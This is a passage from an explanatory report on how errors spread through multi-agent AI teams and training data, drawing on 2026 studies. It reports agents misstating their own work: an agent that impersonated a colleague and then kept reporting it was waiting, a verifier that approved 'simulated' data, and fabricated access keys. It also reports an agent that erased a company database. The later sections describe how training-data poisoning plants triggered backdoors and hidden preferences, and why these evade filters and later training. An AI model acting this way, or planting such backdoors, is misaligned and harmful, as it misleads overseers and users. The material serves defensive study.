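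Catching mistakes doesn't guarantee a better result, though. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because the agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. In a planning task based on Minecraft, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft. The coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

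Independent agents can do better or worse than a single agent, depending on the model. In tests of newer models on web research tasks, independent agents scored 22% lower than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2, but 11% higher when both used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### Messages that correct one agent and mislead another

Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. Sakib and Das (2026) counted both in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, answered 266 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, machine learning and computer networking. Each then read the other's reasoning and answered again.

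| | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 221 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 | 245 | 14 | 10 |

Phi-3 was the weaker model and gained a lot from reading Gemma's reasoning. Gemma gained little, and it did slightly worse on the networking questions, with five wrong answers corrected and six right ones made wrong. Small differences like these could easily be chance, but it makes sense that a message is more likely to help when the sender knows more about the subject than the receiver.

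A third model, Llama 3.2, then acted as a judge, reading both models' reasoning and revised answers and making the final choice, much as a hub might. It got 250 questions right, five more than Gemma had at first. But on networking questions it got 87 of 98, two fewer than Gemma had alone.

In the model of spread, lowering β always helps because only errors spread. In a real team, agents that ignored one another would avoid their colleagues' mistakes but also miss their corrections. Phi-3's 37 corrected answers depended on its tendency to revise its answers.

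### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues tried to block errors without blocking everything else by adding a layer that checks every message passed between agents. The layer splits each message into separate claims and records where each one came from and whether anything has confirmed it. If a claim follows from confirmed ones, it goes through. If it contradicts them, the layer returns the message to the sender to be rewritten, along with the conflicting evidence.

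Many claims do neither, and the operator can choose what happens to them. The least demanding setting labels them as uncertain and passes them on. The middle setting verifies them only if they come from an agent that combines, summarises or decides, such as a hub. The strictest verifies them all, using a knowledge base that the researchers built and the judgment of GPT-4o-mini. The table compares these settings with a simpler method, in which agents review their own messages before sending them. The figures are averages over one toolkit of each shape and over plain and persuasive versions of the planted claim.

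| Method | Results free of the planted claim | Tokens per usable result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Label uncertain claims | 89% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Verify uncertain claims from hubs | 93% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Verify all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 | 218 s |

(Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes, and operators usually pay by the token.)

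Verifying only the claims from hubs and similar agents worked almost as well as verifying everything and used about half the tokens. Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, labels alone kept one kind of persuasive claim out of only 58.3% of results, and verifying the hub's claims raised this to 85.8%. Self-review may even have done harm in LangGraph, where the plain claim reached 26.7% of results with it, compared with at most 11.7% on any kind of task without it.

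The layer depended on being able to stop messages. When the researchers let it check claims but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of results were free of the planted claim, hardly more than the 2.2% with no layer. Singh and Pawar's end check on the financial reports had the same weakness. Two rival methods kept the claim out of 79% and 76% of results, but mostly by disrupting the work. Only 11% and 16% of their runs, respectively, produced a usable result without the claim.

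Verification was probably easier in these tests than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers had built the knowledge base themselves. A company's agents often deal with facts that aren't in any such knowledge base, like the current address of an internal data source, and the layer would have to leave those claims marked as uncertain.

The paper also argues that teams become harder to correct over time. When a correction came at the second step, the team had produced one round of work containing the error, and by the sixth step it had produced 3.9. But this measure counts the erroneous work produced before the correction, so it rises with any delay. It shows that late corrections leave more to clean up, not that agents resist them. A late correction may still be harder because errors can become more difficult to check as agents rewrite them, as they did in the financial chain.

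### When a hub protects a team

If every agent in a four-agent star were equally likely to start an error, the rates Xie and colleagues measured would give an average spread of 32% in LangGraph and 37% in CrewAI. In the meshes, the notice reached every agent. By this rough comparison, a star is much safer than a mesh, but its hub would account for 77% of the spread in LangGraph and 68% in CrewAI.

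A hub protects the team from a worker's mistake if it can recognise the mistake and keep it out of its own messages. Like any checkpoint, the hub needs information from a source other than the worker, such as the original document or another worker's independent result.

The hub endangers the team when its own instructions contain an error, or when it accepts a false claim and includes it in its summary. Every worker then receives the error from the agent it is supposed to follow. If the workers' reports later agree with the hub, their agreement is no better evidence than the agreement between copied protein labels.

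Giving the hub the best available model may not solve this. Kim and colleagues combined a strong and a weak model from each of three companies, and in all three cases the team did slightly better when the weak model was the coordinator. The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so they may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a strong coordinator can make up for weak workers.

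The more useful precaution is to check what the hub sends out, especially claims it took from a single worker or from old instructions. Workers also need a way to question an instruction. A worker that tries to open the data source and finds that it hasn't moved has better evidence than the hub, but that helps only if the worker reports it and the hub takes the report into account.

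## Failed agent runs in which the contradicting evidence went unused

A team of agents can have the information that would expose an error and still fail because none of them acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence had reached an agent that either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on.

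The paper illustrates the problem with a run from outside the 95. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It had logged into the company's chat program as an administrator. Instead of looking for Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. Two of the screens it saw showed the mistake, but for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

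### Early errors and late failures

Of the 95 runs, 88 came from two systems. In Magentic-One (29 runs), an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager agent assembles a group of expert agents for each task. Claude, an AI model, read the full record of each run and identified the earliest error that led to the final failure.

In these 88 runs, the median seed error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, agents typically reused the wrong information at about five points. Not all of these were handoffs between agents, since an agent can also act on its own earlier mistake.

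The most common seed errors (42%) were bad decisions by agents that had enough information to make better ones. Another 26% were fabrications. For example, some agents passed placeholder text such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. In 10 CaptainAgent runs, the manager passed on a garbled or different task, so the experts never received the real question.

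No person checked how reliable Claude's readings were, but people had earlier marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs. The seed error Claude identified was within one step of that mistake in 59% of the runs. When the two differed, the seed error was usually earlier, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that an agent later acted on. This moderately supports the finding that errors enter early, but it doesn't test Claude's judgments about unused evidence.

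### Evidence that nobody acted on

Unlike the reviewer in the financial chain, which had no filing to check the false cost against, many of the agents in these runs had evidence that contradicted the error. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

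The 88% figure covers only failed runs. It doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because teams that use the evidence in time will often succeed and so be left out of the sample.

Some runs may also have ended before the agents could use the evidence. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator crashed. The program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, which hid the failure. These crashes could affect the overall result, because Magentic-One had contradicting evidence in 90% of its runs, compared with 64% for CaptainAgent.

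### Why a new plan kept the old error

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). Teams responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it.

Wang and colleagues found that a new plan typically changed the next action but kept the underlying belief. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a museum's annual report gives the year the museum opened. After several failed searches, the orchestrator detects that the agent is repeating itself and tells it to try another search engine. The agent then uses the new search engine to look for the same report. To escape the loop, the orchestrator would have to reconsider the belief that the report gives the year.

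However, the method made it almost impossible to find a successful repair. Claude was looking for the error that led to the failure, so it would have passed over any error the team had fully repaired and chosen a later one. The teams did sometimes repair errors. In 11 runs, the seed error came after the mistake that people had marked as decisive, mostly because the agents had corrected that mistake and then failed for another reason.

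### Why going back to a saved state often isn't enough

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough to remedy only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same bad instructions. In the other four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared, which restoring one agent would not correct.

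Even in the 35 runs, somebody would have had to notice the error and know roughly when it began, which a saved state cannot show. This is presumably why saved states count as a control that could have both detected and reached the error in only one run.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a partial reset in *LongDS-Bench*. They gave five models 68 data-analysis tasks with about 33 requests each, in which later requests built on earlier results. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% to 69% of failures. In the largest group of these errors, the model's current work was sound but started from a wrong earlier result.

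The researchers then deleted the stored variables and results once during each task but kept the conversation. Accuracy on later requests rose slightly in tasks where it had been below 70% and fell sharply where it had been higher. This makes sense if a reset removes good work along with bad. But some of the pattern would appear without any reset, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the model's first-attempt accuracy, and unusually low or high scores tend to move toward the average on a second attempt.

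### Models that read their own mistakes

An error left in the record can lead a model to make more errors. Sinha and colleagues observed this in their running-total experiment and call it self-conditioning. The length of the record can't explain the effect, because models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was entirely correct. These models also got worse as the share of wrong answers in the record rose.

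Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns worked better, but few tasks allow it. Keeping a running total does, because the model needs only the last total and the next number. The Qwen3 reasoning models that avoided the effect may have done so because they did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs from three more realistic tests and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons.

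When an agent's call to a tool fails, the software usually adds the call and the error message to the record so that the model can learn from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this made six very small models more likely to repeat the call. Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the record, whatever the error message. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

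Deleting the failed call and trying again led to the most repetition. Exact repeats were 2.6 times as common as when the failure stayed in the record, because the model received the same input that had produced the failed call. This suggests that a restored agent also needs some new information, such as a note on what went wrong. The largest model Gumaan tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so current models may behave differently.

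Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the record of a failed attempt before retrying. In data from a software engineering test, 81.2% of tasks succeeded within three attempts, but 98.6% should have if the attempts had been independent. In Yang's model, the gap arises because each step is 7.1 times as likely to fail when an earlier failed attempt is still in the record.

But differences in task difficulty could produce the same gap. If 73% of the tasks always succeeded and the rest succeeded on about 12% of attempts, the overall results after one and three attempts would match these figures, even if no attempt had affected another. Yang's fit therefore can't show that the record caused the failures. The experiments by Sinha's team and Gumaan are better evidence because they changed only the record.

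### How often agents recover without help

Agents look more capable of recovering from errors when the sample includes successful runs. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 (52%) without outside help, typically within two or three steps. AI models drafted the annotations, and three researchers checked every one.

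Many of these errors were probably easier to notice than a false belief in a plan. For example, one agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and noticed the mistake at the next step. Recovery also varied by model. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%.

Recovering from only some of the errors was not enough. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none. (Runs with partial recovery contain at least two errors by definition, so their tasks may also have been harder.)

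After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of those of a different type. Perhaps a mistake helps a model when the record also shows its correction, and misleads it otherwise. Some types of error may also be easy to fix every time.

### Controls that could have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls could have detected the error and acted on it, and which one was the most direct. Several controls could count for the same run:

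| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence that the agents left unused | 74% | 11 runs |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% | 17 runs |
| Agents recheck their beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule stops runs that make no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Every stored fact carries its provenance | 38% | 20 runs |
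| A person reviews the work | 33% | 0 runs |

Nobody reran the tasks with any of these controls, so the shares show where a control might help, not how many failures it would prevent. The judge's 74% is close to the 72% of runs that contained evidence against the error and largely repeats that finding. The figure also rests on the assumption that the judge would act on evidence the agents had ignored.

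That is a large assumption, because a verifier had approved something wrong in 44 of the runs. The seed errors in those runs included fabrications, bad decisions and tasks that a manager had garbled. Telling a verifier to be more careful would not tell it whether to look for a fact's source, inspect the environment or reread the user's original question.

Provenance has a lower share but is easier to enforce, because an ordinary program can refuse to store a claim that has no source. This would have stopped most of the fabrications where they entered. An agent that invents a fact may invent a source too, so the program would also have to check that the source exists and supports the claim.

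### Errors that lost their cause on the way

Sometimes the evidence never reaches anyone in a usable form. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant, built from AI models and about 40 scheduled jobs, that sends its owner messages and daily summaries. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated monitoring reported no problem.

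In one of them, the evening summary failed two days in a row. A backup model provider had refused the request because other jobs had used up the free allowance earlier in the day. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but the message lost it in three steps:

1. The program that received the reply wrapped it in a general error, number 502.
2. The next program passed on the error without reading the text inside.
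3. The last program kept only the number and its standard name, "Bad Gateway".

Wu received an alert that contained no information about the allowance. Each program had shortened the message in a reasonable way, but together they removed the only useful part. Wu now requires every program to pass on the original cause of an error.

A second incident combined fan-out with a silent failure. A tool that edits many files at once added the same line to eight scripts but left out the import it needed. The line failed in all eight, and in each script a guard designed to fail open caught the error and skipped the validation the edit should have added. The jobs kept running, and every test passed. Wu had fixed the same kind of missing import in one script two days earlier but had not yet created a check to prevent it elsewhere.

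In a third case, a model treated an error message as research notes. A malformed character had cut short an earlier request to a model, and the system returned an error. A logging mistake put the error text in the file from which the next model read its research notes. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models), and the system sent it out as a routine summary. Wu thinks the most important repair was a small change that sent error messages to a separate channel, so that the model couldn't treat them as notes.

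People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent. The 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because Wu counted only incidents that the tests had missed. For months, 67 monitoring checks also failed silently, running an empty piece of code and passing every time. Wu noticed only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed.

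Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them. For 13 of them, checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of similar failures. The incidents all come from one person's system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified them, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The three incidents are still useful because Wu could trace each error through the programs that handled it.

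### Real incidents that began with an agent's mistake

The 95 failed runs took place in sandboxes (closed test environments), and none changed an outside system. Several real incidents from 2026, described below, come closer to a case where an agent's mistake passes through other automated systems and reaches the public, but none is a well-documented example of the whole sequence.

The closest case is another of Wu's incidents. After dealing with an alert, an agent wrote a note in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as an ordinary file, but the assistant's software reserved that file for a special purpose. Any text in it made the model answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code word from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours every message to the assistant got an empty reply. All the programs worked as designed. The mistake passed through several automated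 steps, but the person who got no answer was the system's own operator. It was also partly a design mistake, because the agent should not have been able to write to that file.

Other incidents may have caused more harm, but it is harder to show that they followed this pattern. In April, a coding agent working in the program Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. The agent did that damage directly, rather than through a wrong output that other programs accepted and passed on. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage*, briefly mentions critical incidents at Amazon and Meta after an agent malfunctioned or somebody used one recklessly, but doesn't give enough detail to trace an error through its handoffs.

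*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI also played a part in some of the November 2026 outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked failures at the US National Security Agency and several large banks to badly implemented fixes for software flaws that AI had found. The AI may have been right about the flaws. The damage came from the fixes or from how staff installed them, so this is not evidence of an agent's error spreading unattended. It does show a weak handoff, since the person who approves a fix may see only the recommendation and not the other systems the fix affects. Microsoft (2026) traced its large email outage that month to a different cause, a hidden Windows defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load.

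Better examples may follow as agents take over more operational work. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses a proposal to have agents respond first to system alarms and call a person only if they cannot solve the problem. Such an agent can change a live system before anybody has read its diagnosis. Hochstein compares this to adding a new automatic controller that is itself among the most complex software ever built.

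## A small number of bad documents in a model's training data

In the earlier chains, someone could find the error afterwards in a file, a database entry or an agent's record. A false statement in training data can affect what a language model writes, but the model doesn't store it as a sentence that someone could look up and delete. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text so that the model predicts such text better. Each document changes many weights, and millions of other documents change the same ones.

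One error can also spread to very many products. Developers first pretrain a base model on a huge collection of general text, mostly from the web, then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen material to teach it to follow instructions. One base model can become a chatbot, a coding agent and a program that reads delivery notes, all starting from the same weights. An error in those weights can reach all of these products, including those whose makers never saw the training data.

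### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports how few bad documents it takes to affect a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They planted 100, 250 or 500 bad documents in the training data and trained each combination of model, data and document count three times.

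The documents taught the model only to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The measure of this effect was the difference in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is, between the model's output with the phrase and without it. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text.

The models did not learn the habit from 100 documents, but with 250, the trigger raised the score by more than 200 in models of every size. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

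| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

(The last two columns follow from the average length of a planted document, 1,680 tokens.)

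If the number of bad documents needed to affect a model stays at about 250 as models grow, larger models are more exposed, because more training data means more places where bad documents can get in. Earlier research had assumed that bad documents must make up a certain share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models safer because someone would have to plant 155,000 documents instead of 7,000.

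Because the number of bad documents needed is roughly constant, a training set can be almost entirely clean and still contain enough of them. The largest model's training text would hold about 155 million documents of this length. If 99.999% of them were sound, about 1,500 would still be bad, six times as many as the experiment needed.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of bad examples still mattered far more than their share of the total.

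However, Anthropic describes the finding as one about simple triggers and low-stakes behaviours, so 250 is not a threshold for errors in general. The clean text presumably never contained the trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicted what the model learned from the bad documents. A false claim about a well-known subject would be contradicted by many correct ones, and 250 copies might not be enough.

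### When the share matters after all

A model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a chosen share of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, doubling the share would double the damage, and if a were 2, it would quadruple it. The fitted values were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

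By this rule, 250 documents among 155 million would hardly affect a model's general quality, but they can teach it a narrow habit. This helps explain why broad tests of ability miss such habits.

Researchers disagree about whether bad fine-tuning data affects larger models more than smaller ones. A team that included Gleave and Pelrine tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible. *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent link with size in 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Ten bad examples, 1% of the training set, produced the planted behaviour in 38.8% of tests on average.

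### Whether later training removes the effect

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish behavior would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this behavior slowly weakened with further training on clean text. Studies from 2026 went further and got different results, partly because they planted different things in the training data.

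In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted in models a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size. They planted a harmful command that an agent would run when a certain kind of text appeared in its input, and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which it produced the command at least once:

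| Model size (parameters) | One kind of trigger | Another kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Here the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 short documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. So planting an action that survives post-training seems to take far more than 250 documents, at least with that trigger.

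The two studies' results may differ because a preference between companies affects ordinary answers, which instruction training changes. An action that depends on a trigger never comes up in clean training, so the training doesn't correct it. Neither study tested this explanation. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but could not afford to train one.

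Later training can even strengthen a planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned a planted behaviour during fine-tuning but showed it in at most 0.2% of tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on other inputs, because the planted behaviour earned higher rewards. A developer who tested the model before this stage could easily have dismissed the 0.2% as noise.

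Adding clean examples does not always help either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on bad examples alone, and it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. With clean examples making up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16%, but only when the prompt contained an instruction from the bad examples. The clean examples lacked this instruction, so the model apparently learned to associate it with the bad behaviour.

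### A meaningless phrase from a bad scan

Researchers planted all of these errors on purpose. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have entered training data by accident. It describes no real technique, but by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 scientific papers, according to Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. They reconstructed its path like this:

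1. A journal called *Bacteriological Reviews* published two papers in the 1950s, printed in columns. When somebody digitised them, the software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.
2. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate mistake in translation. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.
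3. Text containing the phrase entered the training data of language models.
4. The phrase began to appear in more papers in the 2020s.

According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist who checks papers under a pseudonym drew attention to the phrase in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also looks for fraudulent papers, searched for other examples and suggested that the phrase arose when a scan merged two columns of text.

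To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. From what they knew of each model's training data, they concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They could not confirm this because OpenAI and many other developers do not publish exact details of their data.

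The test is good evidence that models learned the phrase, but it can't show that models put it into the later papers. The papers from 2017 and 2019 appeared before GPT-3, so people can make this mistake without a language model. Magazinov suspects that a model produced the phrase and that a network of fraudsters then copied the text from paper to paper. Models could therefore have put the phrase into many of the later papers or only a few.

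The phrase also passed several human checks. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a 2024 paper, a spokesperson said the editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, which are not plants. Elsevier later issued a correction.

One mistake in Common Crawl can reach models from many developers. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes the archive, which is run by a small non-profit and held more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) of data. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training collection, and every document in two others.

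### How one model inherits from another

A fine-tuned copy starts with the base model's weights, so it keeps whatever its own training does not change. The experiments by Hu's and Graf's teams suggest that a planted action or part of a preference can remain after fine-tuning. If someone downloads a base model and trains it on flawless company documents, the resulting model may still have an error from pretraining.

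A model can also inherit traits from another model through synthetic data. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Repeating this over generations can cause a gradual statistical decline in the models, but a single round can pass on a trait that the text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues first reported this second effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

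*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. A student model then trains on the remaining lists, and when asked for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than before.

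In the original experiments, this required the teacher and student to share a base model, and the effect almost disappeared when the two came from different families. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions, if both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's. The student can then pick up traits unrelated to those outputs.

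Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition is not absolute. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which had learned from numbers produced by unbiased models:

| Teacher and student | Students that named the animal more readily than every control | Typical increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
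| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

(Pythia and OLMo are families of small open models. The increase is the median change in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points.)

Sharing a base model therefore makes the effect much stronger when the student learns from lists of numbers. But in another common kind of distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that share a base model.

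The teacher's bias slightly changes how often it picks each number, though the numbers look random. Tang and colleagues made new lists that copied only these frequencies. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Neither kind of list mentions cats, so a filter that searches for mentions of cats would not flag them.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. It depended on the prompt too. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them. Before training, the rate was 9%. Tang's team did find the effect after changing all the weights, but in a far smaller model, so both results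 may be right.

Ordinary text may be a more serious carrier of hidden preferences than lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teacher models with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday questions, then trained student models on those answers. The preference passed between unrelated models, such as from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, even after filters had removed every recognisable reference to the country.

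In most of these tests, all the training examples came from the biased teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of biased examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 biased examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. So the constant number that Souly and colleagues found doesn't apply to every kind of error.

### Checks on the data

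Choosing better sources is the earliest check. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This would probably help, but carefully edited text is scarce. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Respectable sources can also contain errors. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from the archive of a scientific journal.

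Filters already remove most web text. Graf and colleagues put test material into saved web pages and ran them through the standard filters for format, language and quality. Only 5.5% of these pages passed, compared with 7.2% of similar pages without the test material, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters removed most pages whether or not they contained the test material.

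A filter that looks for a specific error can do better, but it would have to catch nearly every document containing the error. If it removed 90% of 2,500 bad documents, 250 would remain. It can also remove accurate documents. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete their own article, which explains that the phrase is nonsense.

Subtle traits are harder still to filter out. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their data, and none reliably removed the bias. In one, a model given an exact description of how the bias had entered the data looked for affected examples. In another, a model rewrote every answer. Clarke's team also found that a dataset that seems harmless when a developer tests it alone can have a different effect after it is mixed with other data.

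### Tests of the finished model

Standard ability tests are almost useless for finding narrow errors. Hu's largest models averaged 58.5% on a set of common tests after pretraining with the planted text and 58.3% without it. In *PoisonForge*, scores on three well-known tests changed by less than one percentage point.

Testing a model for a known error is much more reliable than searching for unknown ones. Anyone can check whether a model completes a sentence with "vegetative electron microscopy", but only because somebody had already noticed the phrase in print. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model sometimes detected the hidden preference. Lai and colleagues used language models as auditors and got a precision of 4.5%, so more than 95% of the models' warnings were false.

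*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports a method that can identify the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* data without prior knowledge of it. That data comes with a clean version for comparison, but a developer who suspects a problem in a real dataset may not have one.

Hu and colleagues recommend limiting which commands an agent can run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These checks can stop a harmful command no matter where the agent learned it. They don't catch a nonsense phrase in a paper or a slight preference for one aircraft maker, because those errors appear in ordinary text and cause no visible failure.

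### What a recall would require

If a developer discovers a serious error after release, it may want to recall the model. To do so properly, it would need to know which models learned from the bad documents, which others started from those models' weights or trained on their output, and which products use any of them. It would need to trace the later models because withdrawing the original does not correct a model that has already learned from it.

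A developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, much as Cloudflare did with its feature file. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only warn them and publish a new version. The downloaded copies will keep working, like the old forks of the react-codeshift instructions.

The developer also needs a replacement for the model. It could return to a saved state from before the model was trained on any of the bad documents, but developers usually shuffle their training data. If 250 bad documents were scattered at random, the first would appear, on average, less than half a percent of the way through training, so almost no saved state would be clean. Graf and colleagues note that a repair may require retraining the model from scratch.

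Many errors do too little harm to justify a full recall. A publisher can catch "vegetative electron microscopy" with a text search, and the Problematic Paper Screener already checks 130 million articles every week for that and other suspicious phrases. The model would still have the error, but the phrase would be less likely to get into print and from there into the next model's training data.

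## Models trained on the output of earlier models

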